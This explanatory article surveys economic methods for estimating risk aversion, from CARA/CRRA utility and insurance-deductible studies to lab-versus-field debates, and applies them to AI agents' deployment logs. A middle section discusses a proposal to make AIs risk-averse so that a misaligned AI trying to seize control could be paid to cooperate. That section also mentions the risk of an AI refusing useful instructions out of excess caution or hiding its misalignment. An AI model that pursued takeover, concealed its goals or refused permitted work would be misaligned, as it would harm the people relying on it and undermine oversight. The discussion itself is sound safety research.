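# Estimating AI agents' risk aversion from deployment logs: what insurance, game-show and betting studies can and cannot lend

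## Risk aversion, and how a choice can reveal it

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble that pays the same amount on average. Someone who takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100 is risk-averse, because the flip pays $50 on average. Economists first measured the trait by offering volunteers gambles in laboratories. Later they studied choices people make for their own reasons and with their own money, such as which insurance deductible to take or which horse to back. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) surveys this later work and traces it to doubts about whether laboratory behavior carries over to ordinary life.

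The same question now comes up for AI agents, which are language models with tools and permission to act for a user or company, their principal. A working agent leaves a deployment log, a record of its inputs, tool calls, written reasoning, outputs and observed results. An agent that pays extra for a refundable fare has made a choice under risk, much as a household does when it buys insurance. To estimate an agent's risk aversion from its log, a researcher would need the methods that economists developed for people.

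### Lotteries and utility

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. For example, going uninsured could be a lottery with a 5% chance of losing $10,000 and a 95% chance of losing nothing. Paying $600 for full cover is also a lottery, with a single outcome: a certain cost of $600. The menu is the set of all options open to the chooser, with their prices.

In expected utility theory, the chooser picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of utility:

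EU = μ₁u(w + x₁) + μ₂u(w + x₂) + … + μₙu(w + xₙ)

Here w is the chooser's wealth beforehand, each x is an outcome, and each μ is the probability the chooser attaches to it. The shape of u fully describes the chooser's attitude toward risk. If u is a straight line, the chooser is risk-neutral and cares only about the average outcome. If u flattens as wealth rises, with each extra dollar adding less than the one before, the chooser is risk-averse. If u steepens, the chooser is risk-loving.

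A handful of choices cannot trace out a whole curve, so most researchers assume a shape with one free number in it. Constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, is the form

u(y) = −exp(−ry)/r

where r is the risk aversion coefficient. At r = 0 the form becomes u(y) = y, which is risk neutrality. A CARA chooser treats a given gamble the same way rich or poor. That suits the researcher, who often has no data on wealth, but most economists think it false of people, who seem to mind a fixed gamble less as they get richer. Constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, allows for this:

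u(y) = y^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or ln y when ρ = 1

With CRRA, a person's attitude to gambling a given fraction of their wealth stays the same as their wealth changes, but the researcher has to know or guess that wealth. For small gambles, the CARA coefficient r and the CRRA coefficient ρ are linked by r = ρ/w, where w is wealth. An r of 0.0001 corresponds to a ρ of 2 for someone with $20,000 and 10 for someone with $100,000.

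CARA utility also has a ceiling, since it never rises above zero no matter how large y becomes. Barseghyan and colleagues recount economist Matthew Rabin's result that a person who rejects an even chance to lose $10 or win $10.10 at every level of wealth must also reject an even chance to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large. Under CARA, turning down the small bet requires an r of about 0.001, and at that r a $1,000 loss takes away more utility than an infinite win could add. Rabin concluded that expected utility could not be a good account of how people behave over small and moderate stakes. Researchers kept using it, partly because it is tractable and partly because a single bet may poorly represent one decision in a long life. But an estimate of r from small bets is suspect when applied to large ones.

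### What one purchase reveals

Take the loss of $10,000 with probability 5%, an example from the same survey. On average it costs $500. Let z be the most that a CARA household would pay for full cover. At that price the household is indifferent between buying and going without, and wealth drops out of the equation:

exp(rz) = 0.05 exp(10,000r) + 0.95

A household would pay up to $500 if its r is near zero, $824 if r = 0.0001, and $1,386 if r = 0.0002. Each r gives one z, and z always rises with r.

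An insurer's records contain a price and a decision, but not z. If the household buys at $1,000, its z is at least $1,000, and solving the equation shows that its r is at least 0.000137. If the same household would have declined at $1,400, its r is at most 0.000202. Each purchase therefore gives a lower bound on r and each refusal an upper bound, so the researcher learns most from prices close to z. A purchase at $300 shows only that the household is not strongly risk-loving.

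All of this assumes that the household gives the loss a weight of exactly 5%. Suppose that it gives it some other weight, Ω(μ). The equation becomes

exp(rz) = Ω(μ) exp(rL) + 1 − Ω(μ)

where L is the size of the loss. The gap between Ω(μ) and μ is a probability distortion. It may come from a mistaken belief about the odds or from giving too much weight to odds that the household knows perfectly well, and a purchase looks the same either way. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2016), in *Appendix to Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, show that several other theories, including one version of loss aversion and two of disappointment aversion, reduce to this same formula when a lottery has only two outcomes. They differ only in what they imply about Ω.

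The distortion greatly affects the estimate of r. If the household weights the loss at 10% instead of 5%, it will pay $1,000 for full cover even if r is zero. A maximum price of $1,000 therefore fits either a risk-averse household that has the odds right or a risk-neutral one that doubles them. No amount of further data on full cover for this one risk will distinguish the two.

A second policy, which leaves the household to pay the first $5,000 of any loss, can tell the two households apart. The risk-neutral household with doubled odds will pay at most $500 for it, half of what it will pay for full cover. The risk-averse household will pay about $650, because the policy still covers the worst part of the loss, which that household cares about most. The example illustrates a result that Barseghyan and colleagues prove for a broad class of utility functions, that the maximum prices a household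 will pay for two different deductibles are compatible with only one combination of risk aversion and distortion.

Economists call this property identification. A quantity is identified if only one value of it is compatible with the data and the assumptions. A large sample does not guarantee identification. With data on a million households choosing whether to buy full cover, we could estimate the distribution of z to the nearest dollar and still be unable to separate r from Ω.

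When the data cannot identify a single value of r, they may still narrow it to a range, which is called partial identification. If the household buys full cover at $1,000 and refuses it at $1,400, and the researcher assumes only that Ω is between 5% and 10%, then r is between 0 and 0.000202. This range reflects the researcher's uncertainty about Ω, and it includes zero, so the household may not be risk averse.

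### From a field setting to an estimate

Barseghyan and colleagues describe three steps that studies of individual choices typically follow. First, the researcher finds a setting in which people choose between risky options and gets data on both the menus and the choices. Second, the researcher translates each situation into a choice among lotteries. Third, the researcher adds some kind of variation between choosers, because the bare theory wrongly predicts that everyone with the same preferences, beliefs and menu will make the same choice.

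Most of the judgment goes into the translation. Even for insurance deductibles, where the menu seems simple, the researcher has to decide whether the household considered every deductible on the list, including those that almost nobody picks. Records from one company also leave out what its rivals were offering. The researcher must then decide which outcomes to include, and some studies assume that a household has at most one loss a year, ignoring the small chance of two. Beliefs are the hardest part. Usually the researcher estimates the chance of a claim from claims records and assumes that the household believes the same number. Most studies also assume away moral hazard, meaning any change in the chance of loss caused by the cover itself, as when an insured driver parks less carefully. The worked example stipulated all of these matters, but in a field study each one is an assumption that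 can change the estimate of r.

The third step starts from the fact that households that look identical in the data choose differently from identical menus, and that experimental subjects often give different answers when asked the same question twice. People differ in ways that nobody recorded, and they also make mistakes, get bored or change their minds. A language model can also make different decisions when given the same prompt, because it normally draws its words at random from a probability distribution.

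One usual repair adds noise to utility. Each option gets its expected utility V plus a random term, and the chooser takes whichever total is highest. With the most common assumption about the random term, the probability of choosing option X is

exp(V(X)/σ) divided by the sum of exp(V/σ) over all the options

where σ sets the amount of noise. The other repair leaves the utilities alone and spreads the preferences. Each chooser, or each occasion of choosing, has its own r, drawn from a distribution that the researcher tries to recover. The probability of an option is then the share of that distribution for which the option is best. (Some studies spread beliefs in the same way.)

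The choice between them sounds like a technicality. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, a paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2018, show that it isn't. Their example sets $5 for sure against a gamble that pays $60 with probability 10% and $1 otherwise. A CRRA chooser prefers the gamble if its coefficient is below about 0.19 and the $5 if it is above. A more risk-averse chooser should therefore take the gamble less often. With σ and the spread of preferences both set to one, the two models give these probabilities of taking it:

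| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Noise added to utility | Spread of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% |

In the added-noise column, the probability of taking the gamble falls until the coefficient reaches about 0.75, then rises back toward one half. As the coefficient rises, the utilities of these outcomes get closer together while the noise stays the same size, so a very cautious chooser looks almost random. This creates an identification problem, because a chooser who takes the gamble a third of the time could have a coefficient of 0.32 or 2. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem arises for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can rank, under both CARA and CRRA, as long as the noise is independent across options.

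Estimates of risk aversion also depend on how the model explains inconsistent choices. A re-estimation using data from an experiment with 253 subjects gave a coefficient of 0.66 with added noise and 0.75 with preferences that vary. Among the most risk-averse subjects, the gap was wider, at 1.46 and 1.87. Barseghyan and colleagues accept that added noise can distort estimates, but think it does little harm when the researcher assumes that everyone shares one coefficient, because the estimate of the noise parameter σ can adjust. They worry more about studies that let risk aversion differ between people but use the same fixed σ for everyone, since the noise then affects the most cautious people most.

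A model with spread preferences gives zero probability to any choice that no value of r could justify, such as a policy that is worse than another on the menu whatever happens. In one insurance study that the survey describes, 13% of households made such a choice. A researcher using this model has to drop those households or allow for mistakes after all. This looks like a dilemma for agent logs, because agents do make plain errors. An estimate will be wrong if it treats every error as a taste for risk or if it attributes real caution to noise.

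### Why anyone wants r for an AI agent

The usual reason to estimate a coefficient of risk aversion is to predict choices. Past purchases cover only the products that were on sale, but a coefficient also covers products that nobody has offered yet, if the model behind it is right. A principal whose money an agent spends would like to know in advance how the agent will handle a new kind of gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) connect this to alignment, arguing that an agent serves its user best when its attitude to risk suits the user's goals, and that it can fail by being too cautious or too bold.

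Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, gives a more ambitious reason. It proposes that companies train AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. The proposal is a response to misalignment, the possibility that an AI ends up with goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned AI might try to seize control, and one way to discourage it is to pay it to cooperate. But if the AI is risk-neutral and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, the payment has to exceed half the universe.

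With CARA, the price is much lower. Suppose r is 0.01 per dollar and the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that its developers will honor their offer. Because utility has a ceiling, a successful takeover is worth at most 1 on a scale where getting nothing is worth 0, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)). That exceeds 0.5 when x is a little over $393, which is why Forethought gives a figure of $394. Paid as a wage to an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year, this comes to about ten cents a day. This kind of behavior is the goal here, though Rabin treated it as a reason to reject the theory for people.

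Forethought also prefers CARA because a CARA agent's choices do not depend on what it already owns or expects to receive, so a trainer can tell whether a choice was correct without knowing either. The argument holds for a wide range of r. At r = 0.000001 the payment rises to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for very capable systems. At values well above 0.01, the AI starts to prefer stealing $10 with near certainty over earning a larger but less certain wage. No payment works on an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. One of the first steps Forethought asks companies to take is to measure how risk-averse their current systems are.

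The main objection is that such training may generalize in unintended ways. Training on one narrow behavior can change how a model behaves elsewhere, and text written by people contains many risk-averse characters who are also timid or unambitious. Forethought raises this objection itself, along with a worse case in which an AI that cares about human welfare, and is risk-averse about it, might refuse a useful instruction because of a tiny chance of disaster. Caution could also undermine the deals, since an AI that avoids every risk may not admit that it is misaligned, whatever the payment. Or caution learned on small gambles could disappear when the prize is control of the world.

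*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence on the side effects. The researchers used a written description of a risk-averse character to train four open-weight models toward CARA with r = 0.01. The models became substantially more risk-averse, though the effect was much smaller in one model family than in the other. All four also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which the training was not meant to produce. The largest, Gemma-4-31B, was over-cautious on every item in a set of gambles near the point of indifference. These models are small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to larger ones, but they suggest that training for risk aversion can make a model more cautious than intended and change its other preferences.

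The available figures on current AI systems' risk aversion come from controlled elicitation, in which researchers set the options and the odds. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a coin flip for 20 tokens against various sure amounts to find each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values as much as the flip. This was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, which implies an r of about 0.05 per token. It rose to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other leading models, and its answers varied more from run to run. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) instead uses a regression to separate how strongly a model reacts to rising risk from how cautious it is overall.

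None of these numbers transfers directly to a deployed agent. A coefficient per token in a game cannot be used as a coefficient per dollar. Forethought's proposal concerns resources that the AI itself controls, whereas a deployed agent mostly handles someone else's. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what a model does in more agentic settings. Deployment logs record behavior in those settings, but they usually omit the odds and often omit the options the agent did not choose.

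## Four views on whether behavior records can reveal risk aversion

Records of human choices have similar gaps, and economists have dealt with them in four main ways. Some fill the gaps with an explicit model, an approach called structural estimation. Some study only settings where they can observe the options and the odds. Some report a range for r instead of a single value, and others run experiments rather than rely on the records. Many economists use more than one approach, but they disagree about how far to trust estimates of risk aversion from ordinary behavior.

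### Structural estimation

A structural model describes the whole process behind a choice, including the options, the chooser's beliefs, the utility function and the reasons similar people choose differently. The researcher then looks for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. For example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used car insurance records to estimate drivers' accident risk and risk aversion together.

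The main argument for this approach is that many practical questions concern choices nobody has faced yet. Barseghyan and colleagues imagine a regulator who wants every insurance policy to carry a $2,500 deductible. Insurers have sold only full cover, and past sales show demand falling steadily from every household at a price of $1,000 to none at $2,000. The regulator cannot tell from those sales alone how many households would buy the new policy. With a model of risk, a researcher can estimate the distribution of r from the old sales and use it to predict the new ones. If each household faces a 5% chance of losing $10,000 and weights that chance correctly, about 54% of them would buy the new policy at $1,300.

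In the same example, suppose instead that households weight the loss at 10%. A model with this weight fits past sales exactly as well, but it predicts that only about 42% would buy at $1,300. A researcher who picked the wrong model could not detect the mistake from past sales. Structural estimators can look for data that separate the two models, such as choices among several deductibles, and can state their remaining assumptions so that others can challenge them.

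They also argue that we need a model to judge whether a policy makes people better off. If households buy insurance because they overestimate their risk, the regulator has to decide whether to judge their welfare by their own beliefs or by the true odds. The regulator could not tell from a demand curve alone that this choice was necessary.

### Known menus and known odds

Another response is to avoid most of the guesswork by choosing the setting carefully. On the game show *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant knows which prizes are still in play and that each is equally likely to be in the chosen case, and must accept or refuse a stated cash offer. A researcher watching the show has the same information. The researcher doesn't have to estimate an accident rate or account for rival insurers' missing prices, and the sums are much larger than most laboratories could afford. On this view, a small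 number of choices with clear odds is more useful than a very large number of insurance records that need heavy interpretation.

However, such settings are rare and unusual, and so are the people in them. Knowing the odds also doesn't determine how much weight a contestant gives them, so researchers still have to separate r from probability distortion, although ignorance of the odds becomes a less likely explanation for the contestant's choices.

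### Reporting a range

In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski objects to how structural researchers use single estimates to recommend policies. He bases his argument on what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that the more a researcher assumes, the less credible the conclusion is. Manski points out that a researcher who makes strong enough assumptions can reach certainty from any data, so the hard part is deciding which assumptions to believe.

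His alternative is to begin with what the data imply on their own, add only credible assumptions, and report every value that survives. The household from the previous section, which bought full cover at $1,000 and would have refused it at $1,400, shows how this works. Its range for r depends on what the researcher is willing to assume about the weight it gives to a loss with a 5% chance:

| Assumption about the weight | Values of r that remain |
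|---|---|
| None | Any value, including negative ones |
| Between 5% and 10% | 0 to 0.000202 |
| Between 5% and 7% | 0.000074 to 0.000202 |
| Exactly 5% | 0.000137 to 0.000202 |

The two choices are the same in every row. The finding that this household is risk-averse comes from assuming it does not overestimate the loss by too much, and a reader who doubts that assumption can see exactly how much of the result depends on it.

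A range can be useful even though, as critics often complain, it is sometimes too vague to act on. Suppose a policy leaves this household to pay the first $5,000 of a loss. If the weight is between 5% and 10%, the most the household would pay for the policy is between $500 and about $990. An insurer planning to charge $400 can predict that the household will buy, and one planning to charge $1,100 can predict that it won't. Only an insurer with a price in between needs a narrower range. Manski's point is that a stronger assumption would give that insurer a more precise answer but no better reason to believe it.

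### Setting the menu in a laboratory

Controlled elicitation removes many of these unknowns. A common tool is the price list, a series of choices between one gamble and a rising sure amount. Someone who prefers a coin flip that pays $20 or nothing to a sure $8, but prefers a sure $9 to the flip, has a CRRA coefficient between about 0.13 and 0.24, if expected utility holds and only the prize matters. The researcher can narrow the interval by adding sure amounts between $8 and $9, which no insurer's records allow.

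*Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) makes the case most clearly. Researchers who estimate risk aversion from field data have to assume that the market meets the conditions their theory requires, whereas in the laboratory they can build those conditions into the experiment. The economist John List had earlier helped start a long dispute over whether laboratory results apply outside the laboratory.

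That dispute began with a paper on generosity and fairness, *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* Levitt and List (2007) argued in it that money is only one influence on laboratory behavior. Results also depend on moral considerations, whether people are being watched, the context of the decision, the size of the stakes and who volunteers. One of their main examples is List's experiment with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. At a card show, where dealers did not know they were being studied, the link between price and quality mostly disappeared unless buyers could check the quality and might come back.

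Levitt and List's model suggests that scrutiny should distort measures of risk aversion less than measures of generosity. In the model, a person trades off wealth against the moral cost of an action. Levitt and List note that a choice between a stock index and a bond index has no moral side, so the model reduces to ordinary wealth maximization. Their companion article, *Viewpoint* (2007), extends the critique to games in which doing the right thing need not cost money, and argues that behavior in them still depends on the situation as well as on preferences.

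Volunteering is a more direct problem for measuring risk aversion. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, describe work by Robert Slonim and colleagues on who turns up for experiments. Slonim's model predicts that uncertain payments will attract people who are less risk-averse, while fixed appointments will attract people who are more risk-averse. If that is right, how researchers recruit subjects can change the average risk aversion of their sample.

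Colin Camerer, an experimental economist, wrote the best-known reply, which Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) describe in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*. Camerer thinks that the differences between laboratory and field affect behavior less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can change most of them when they matter, for instance by recruiting professionals or raising the stakes. He knows of no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a particular setting fail to predict behavior there. He also thinks that results need to carry over to a particular setting when an experiment is meant to guide policy there, but not when it is meant to uncover general principles.

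Kessler and Vesterlund find that last step hard to accept, since a general principle ought to hold in more than one place. As a compromise, they point out that most experiments aim to find the direction of an effect rather than its size, and that both sides largely agree that directions carry over. For example, adding bidders to an auction should lead more of them to overpay, whether they are students or oil executives, even if the amounts differ.

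This compromise does little for risk aversion, because r measures its degree. An insurer can't set a premium, and a principal can't predict how an agent will spend a budget, just from knowing that people usually prefer a sure thing. Al-Ubaydli and List make the same distinction and count deep structural parameters, which include r, among the things that laboratories measure badly. List's 2026 paper is compatible with that position, though it sounds like a reversal, because a laboratory can identify r under conditions that the researcher fully controls and the number may still be wrong for behavior elsewhere. List now recommends estimating such quantities in both the laboratory and the field, and using any disagreement to judge how far the laboratory result extends.

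The evidence on risk in particular counts somewhat against Camerer's view. Charness, Garcia and colleagues, in *Do Measures of Risk Attitude in the Laboratory Predict Behavior Under Risk*, found that laboratory measures predicted behavior in closely related tasks but had no relationship with risk-taking in the field. Camerer could fairly reply that those measures were not designed to mirror the field settings, but that reply means giving up on a single all-purpose test of risk aversion. Levitt and List say that the same caution applies to field data, and they mention that scrutiny on television may be far greater than in any laboratory, which is a problem for anyone who relies on game shows.

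### Why researchers test AI models in experiments

Studies of risk aversion in AI models have so far relied almost entirely on controlled elicitation, partly because a researcher can easily put the same question to a model thousands of times. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gives another reason. A principal cannot write instructions for every tradeoff that an agent will meet, so the agent's default attitude to risk fills the gaps. To measure that default, Buchanan and Foster offer models menus of investments. They control the whole tradeoff by stating each investment's average return and variability and changing these figures from menu to menu.

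They also argue that a language model is easier to study than a person. Before it produces a word, a model gives every word or word fragment a numerical score. When the model must answer "A" or "B", the probability of each answer follows the same formula as the added-noise model that economists use for people. The score replaces expected utility, and temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, replaces σ. At a temperature of one, if A scores one point higher than B and everything else scores very low, the model picks A about 73% of the time. Researchers can read that gap in scores directly from an open-weight model, whereas for a person they have to infer the gap from many choices and assume how the noise behaves.

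That is a real advantage, but it removes only one assumption. To estimate risk aversion from the scores, Buchanan and Foster still have to assume that the scores track utility and that utility has a particular shape. All twelve of their models came out risk-averse, but moving an option to a different place in the menu could change its score. The models also gave one-word answers, whereas in most agent work a model may reason at length and use several tools before it commits any money.

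Some objections to human experiments are weaker for AI models. Self-selection by volunteers is not a problem, because researchers can test exactly the model that a company deploys. Other objections are stronger, because the model in the experiment usually lacks the tools, memory and standing instructions that a deployed agent has, and it has no money at stake. There is also some evidence that the results depend on the test used. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that models' answers to personality-style surveys predicted how risky their advice on real dilemmas was, but their choices between lotteries did not.

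### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about what a researcher can claim to know, including which options people had. Experimenters and researchers who study game shows know the options. Structural estimators who work with insurance records often assume that customers considered every policy the insurer offered. Supporters of bounds prefer not to assume which policies customers considered, and they accept a wider range for r as a result.

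Studies differ in how much the researcher knows about the chooser's beliefs. Experiments and game shows state the odds, although people may not fully believe them. Insurance researchers usually have to assume that customers' beliefs match the claims records. If that assumption is wrong, they can make the kind of error that separates 54% from 42% in the regulator's forecast.

**Does the researcher know how the cases entered the data?** Drivers choose their insurer, contestants apply to appear on television, and students sign up for experiments. A structural model can account for this selection if the researcher has some information about the people who stayed out. Without that information, the researcher can report a range of estimates that allows for them. Researchers testing a language model can choose the cases directly, but a deployment log contains only the tasks that users chose to give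 the agent.

**Is there one stable preference to find?** If r changes from one setting to another, even perfect records of menus, beliefs and selection would not be enough. An estimate from insurance would not predict investment, and an estimate from a price list would not predict what an agent does with a travel budget. This problem especially affects controlled elicitation, because its estimates are nearly always applied outside the setting that produced them. The only way to find out whether r is stable is to measure the same chooser in several settings and compare the results.

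## Insurance deductibles: separating risky people from cautious people

People buy insurance both because they dislike risk and because they expect to claim. Those who did not mind risk would rarely pay more for cover than it returns on average. But a driver who pays extra for a low deductible (the part of each loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything) may dislike risk or may just have a lot of accidents. Economists call the tendency of high-risk people to buy more cover adverse selection, and a researcher who ignores it will mistake some bad drivers for cautious ones. Similarly, an AI agent that always books refundable fares may be cautious, or it may work for someone whose plans often change.

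In 1994, Charles Cicchetti and Jeffrey Dubin made an early attempt to estimate risk aversion from insurance choices, using data on whether households insured their home telephone wiring. Such wiring seldom fails, the sums are small, and customers do not know in advance what a repair will cost. Customers may also buy the insurance for reasons other than risk aversion. Cohen and Einav's *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice* (2007) repeats a story from Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler about a colleague who bought it to get better service when something went wrong. Cohen and Einav studied deductibles because such motives are less likely to affect a choice between policies that differ only in premium and deductible.

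### Car insurance in Israel

Cohen and Einav studied an Israeli company that sold car insurance directly to drivers, using records of the deductible options, choices and later claims of all 105,800 new customers from November 1994 to October 1999. A typical driver could pay about $55 more a year for a low deductible and save $182 on every claim. On average, this saves money for anyone who expects more than 0.30 claims a year (55/182). The average driver made 0.245, yet 18% chose the low deductible. Those who did averaged 0.309 claims a year, against 0.232 for drivers with the regular deductible, so adverse selection explains some of the purchases.

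To bring in risk aversion, Cohen and Einav translate each policy into a lottery. The driver pays the premium for certain and, with some probability, also pays the deductible. Drivers could cancel at any time and pay only for the months they had used, so the model treats the choice as covering a very short period, in which a second claim is too unlikely to matter. A driver who expects λ claims a year is indifferent between the two deductibles when

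Δp · u′(w) = λ[u(w − d₁) − u(w − d₂)]

Here Δp is the extra annual premium, d₁ is the low deductible and d₂ the regular one. The left side is the utility that the driver gives up by paying more, and the right side is the utility that the low deductible saves on claims in an average year. If u is roughly quadratic near the driver's current wealth, the driver is indifferent at a risk aversion coefficient of

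r₀ = (Δp/(λΔd) − 1)/d̄

where Δd is the gap between the two deductibles and d̄ is their average. A driver with an r above r₀ buys the low deductible. For the typical menu, with deductibles of about $270 and $450, r₀ depends heavily on the driver's claim rate:

| Expected claims per year | r₀ per dollar |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0028 |
| 0.20 | 0.0014 |
| 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| 0.30 | almost zero |

A driver with a claim rate (λ) of 0.15 and an r of 0.003 makes the same choice as one with a claim rate of 0.25 and an r of 0.001. Cohen and Einav need to model claims as well as choices to tell such drivers apart. They assume that drivers know their own λ, that the deductible does not affect it, and that claims follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events. Both λ and r vary between drivers with the same recorded characteristics. Cohen and Einav give each a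 lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and allow the two to be correlated.

### What each kind of data contributes

One driver's claims are weak evidence of that driver's risk, since a good driver can have a bad year, but claim counts across many drivers show how much risk varies. The 77,071 customers whose policies ran for at least 0.9 of a year averaged 0.227 claims each. If they had all had the same claim rate, the Poisson formula would give about 1,710 of them two or more claims, but 2,077 had that many. Recorded traits such as driving experience explain some of the excess, and in the model the rest comes from hidden differences in λ. This step doesn't use deductible choices, which leaves them for estimating r.

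The share of drivers who buy the low deductible from a single menu gives only one point on the distribution of r for each level of risk, so estimating more of the distribution requires different menus. The company set the regular deductible at half the regular premium, up to a cap that affected about a third of customers and changed from time to time. It also tried slightly different formulas for six months in 1995. Similar drivers who joined at different times therefore faced different values of r₀, and the share who bought the low deductible at each value traces out part of the distribution. Outside the range of these menus, the shape of the distribution comes from the lognormal assumption.

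Cohen and Einav estimate the correlation between risk and risk aversion by comparing customers' deductible choices with their claims. Among the same 77,071 customers, 19% of those with no claims had the low deductible, compared with 24% of those with one claim and 31% of those with two. The share would rise somewhat even if risk aversion were unrelated to risk, because drivers with more claims tend to be worse risks and gain more from a low deductible. The model attributes any departure from that expected pattern to correlation. Cohen and Einav put the correlation between the unobserved parts of risk and risk aversion at 0.84, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of claims. When they replaced the Poisson distribution with one that makes repeat claims rarer, the correlation became −0.92, while the mean of r hardly changed.

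### A few very cautious drivers

The estimated mean of r is 0.0019 per shekel and the median is 0.0000073. In dollars, these become 0.0067 and 0.000026. Cohen and Einav also express each value as a bet, giving the most that a driver would risk losing on a coin flip that might win $100:

| Customer | r per dollar | Most the customer would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.0000023 | $99.98 |
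| Median | 0.000026 | $99.74 |
| 75th percentile | 0.00029 | $97.14 |
| 90th percentile | 0.0027 | $78.34 |
| Mean r | 0.0067 | $56.05 |
| 95th percentile | 0.0099 | $49.37 |

More than 90% of customers have an r below the mean, because a lognormal distribution has a long right tail. Its mean is exp(s²/2) times its median, where s is the standard deviation of log r. Cohen and Einav estimate s at 3.15 for drivers with the same recorded characteristics, which makes the mean about 140 times the median. Differences in those characteristics raise the ratio to about 260. The estimated spread is this large because many drivers with modest claim rates bought the low deductible, which the model can explain only by strong risk aversion, while more than 80% of customers turned it down.

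The length of the tail is partly an assumption. At average prices and the average claim rate, a purchase implies only that r is above about 0.001 per dollar, and the assumed lognormal shape determines how far above. Cohen and Einav tested this by giving every buyer the lowest r that would justify the purchase, and everyone else an r of zero. The mean fell to 0.0013 per dollar, a fifth of the main estimate. This approach is similar to the ranges that Manski recommends, and its result is probably the safer number to quote, although the method still assumes that nobody is risk-loving.

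The low median depends on leaving two of the company's deductibles out of the model. The high and very high deductibles together attracted about 1% of customers, and Cohen and Einav excluded them because they were unsure whether salespeople regularly mentioned them. They note that including these options would raise the estimates a lot. At average prices and the average claim rate, a driver who considered the high deductible and still took the regular one must have an r of at least 0.0007 per dollar, more than 25 times the reported median. So we can call the typical driver nearly risk-neutral only if that driver never seriously considered the high deductible.

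Sales tactics affect the estimates too. The estimated r for customers who joined in the fifth year is about one fiftieth of that for otherwise similar customers who joined in the first. Israeli drivers' risk aversion is unlikely to have fallen that much in four years. A simpler explanation came from company executives, who told Cohen and Einav that over time they had directed the sales staff to focus on the regular deductible.

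The lottery also leaves out losses that the insurer did not record, such as the driver's time and the price of any rental car. If these losses equal the average deductible, every estimate of r should be half as large, because the driver stands to lose twice as much and needs less risk aversion to want protection.

The estimate of risk aversion also depends on what drivers believe about their own claim rates, which they may not know. Cohen and Einav tried a version in which each driver starts out with the average driver's odds and learns only from their own claims. The mean of r fell from 0.0067 to 0.0042 per dollar. The change is modest, but this version still assumes that drivers as a group neither overestimate nor underestimate their risk. Cohen and Einav acknowledge that, because the model estimates risk from claims, it counts everything else that affects the choice of deductible as risk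 aversion. An overconfident driver, for example, looks less risk-averse.

Finally, the company had only about 7% of the market, and its customers were younger and better educated than Israelis in general. People willing to try a new kind of insurer may also be more willing to take risks, in which case the estimates are too low for the country as a whole. Cohen and Einav had no data on rivals' prices, so they did not model who chose the company. Instead they split the sample in several ways, such as by whether customers later renewed, and estimated mean risk aversion ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0031 per shekel.

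### Too much caution to be risk aversion

Other economists doubted that the curvature of the utility function could explain choices like these at all. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied home insurance and found that most customers chose low deductibles even though the extra premium cost them far more than the lower deductible saved them on average. If expected utility is the right model and the customers knew their risks, their coefficients of relative risk aversion would have to be in the hundreds, whereas economists usually assume low single digits.

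Cohen and Einav could attribute such purchases to an unusually cautious minority, but that does not work for Sydnor's customers, since most of them bought the extra cover. Even for a minority, the estimated risk aversion is strangely high. In the CARA version of Cohen and Einav's model, the mean r is 0.0031 per dollar. Someone with that r would refuse a coin flip that risked $225, no matter how large the prize.

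Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, argue that households mind risk less than they seem to, but give too much weight to the chance of a claim. They used a large American insurer's records on 4,170 households. Each household had chosen three deductibles, one for car collisions, one for other damage to the car and one for the home. The researchers estimated each household's chance of a claim, μ, from the records of more than 400,000 households. They then let the household act on a distorted weight Ω(μ) instead. The value of a policy with premium p and deductible d is

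U = −[p + Ω(μ)d] − (r/2)[(1 − Ω(μ))p² + Ω(μ)(p + d)²]

The first bracket is the average cost of the policy at the distorted odds. The second bracket is the average squared cost, so r measures how much a household minds large losses in particular. Barseghyan and colleagues add random noise to U to allow for inconsistent choices, and they let Ω take almost any shape.

Researchers can separate risk aversion (r) from distorted claim probabilities (Ω) because the insurer offered more than two deductibles. A household with a 5% chance of a claim might pay $50 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500 because it treats that chance as 10%, or because it is risk-averse, with an r of 0.0022. It would pay another $25 to go from $500 to $250 in the first case, but only $18.61 in the second.

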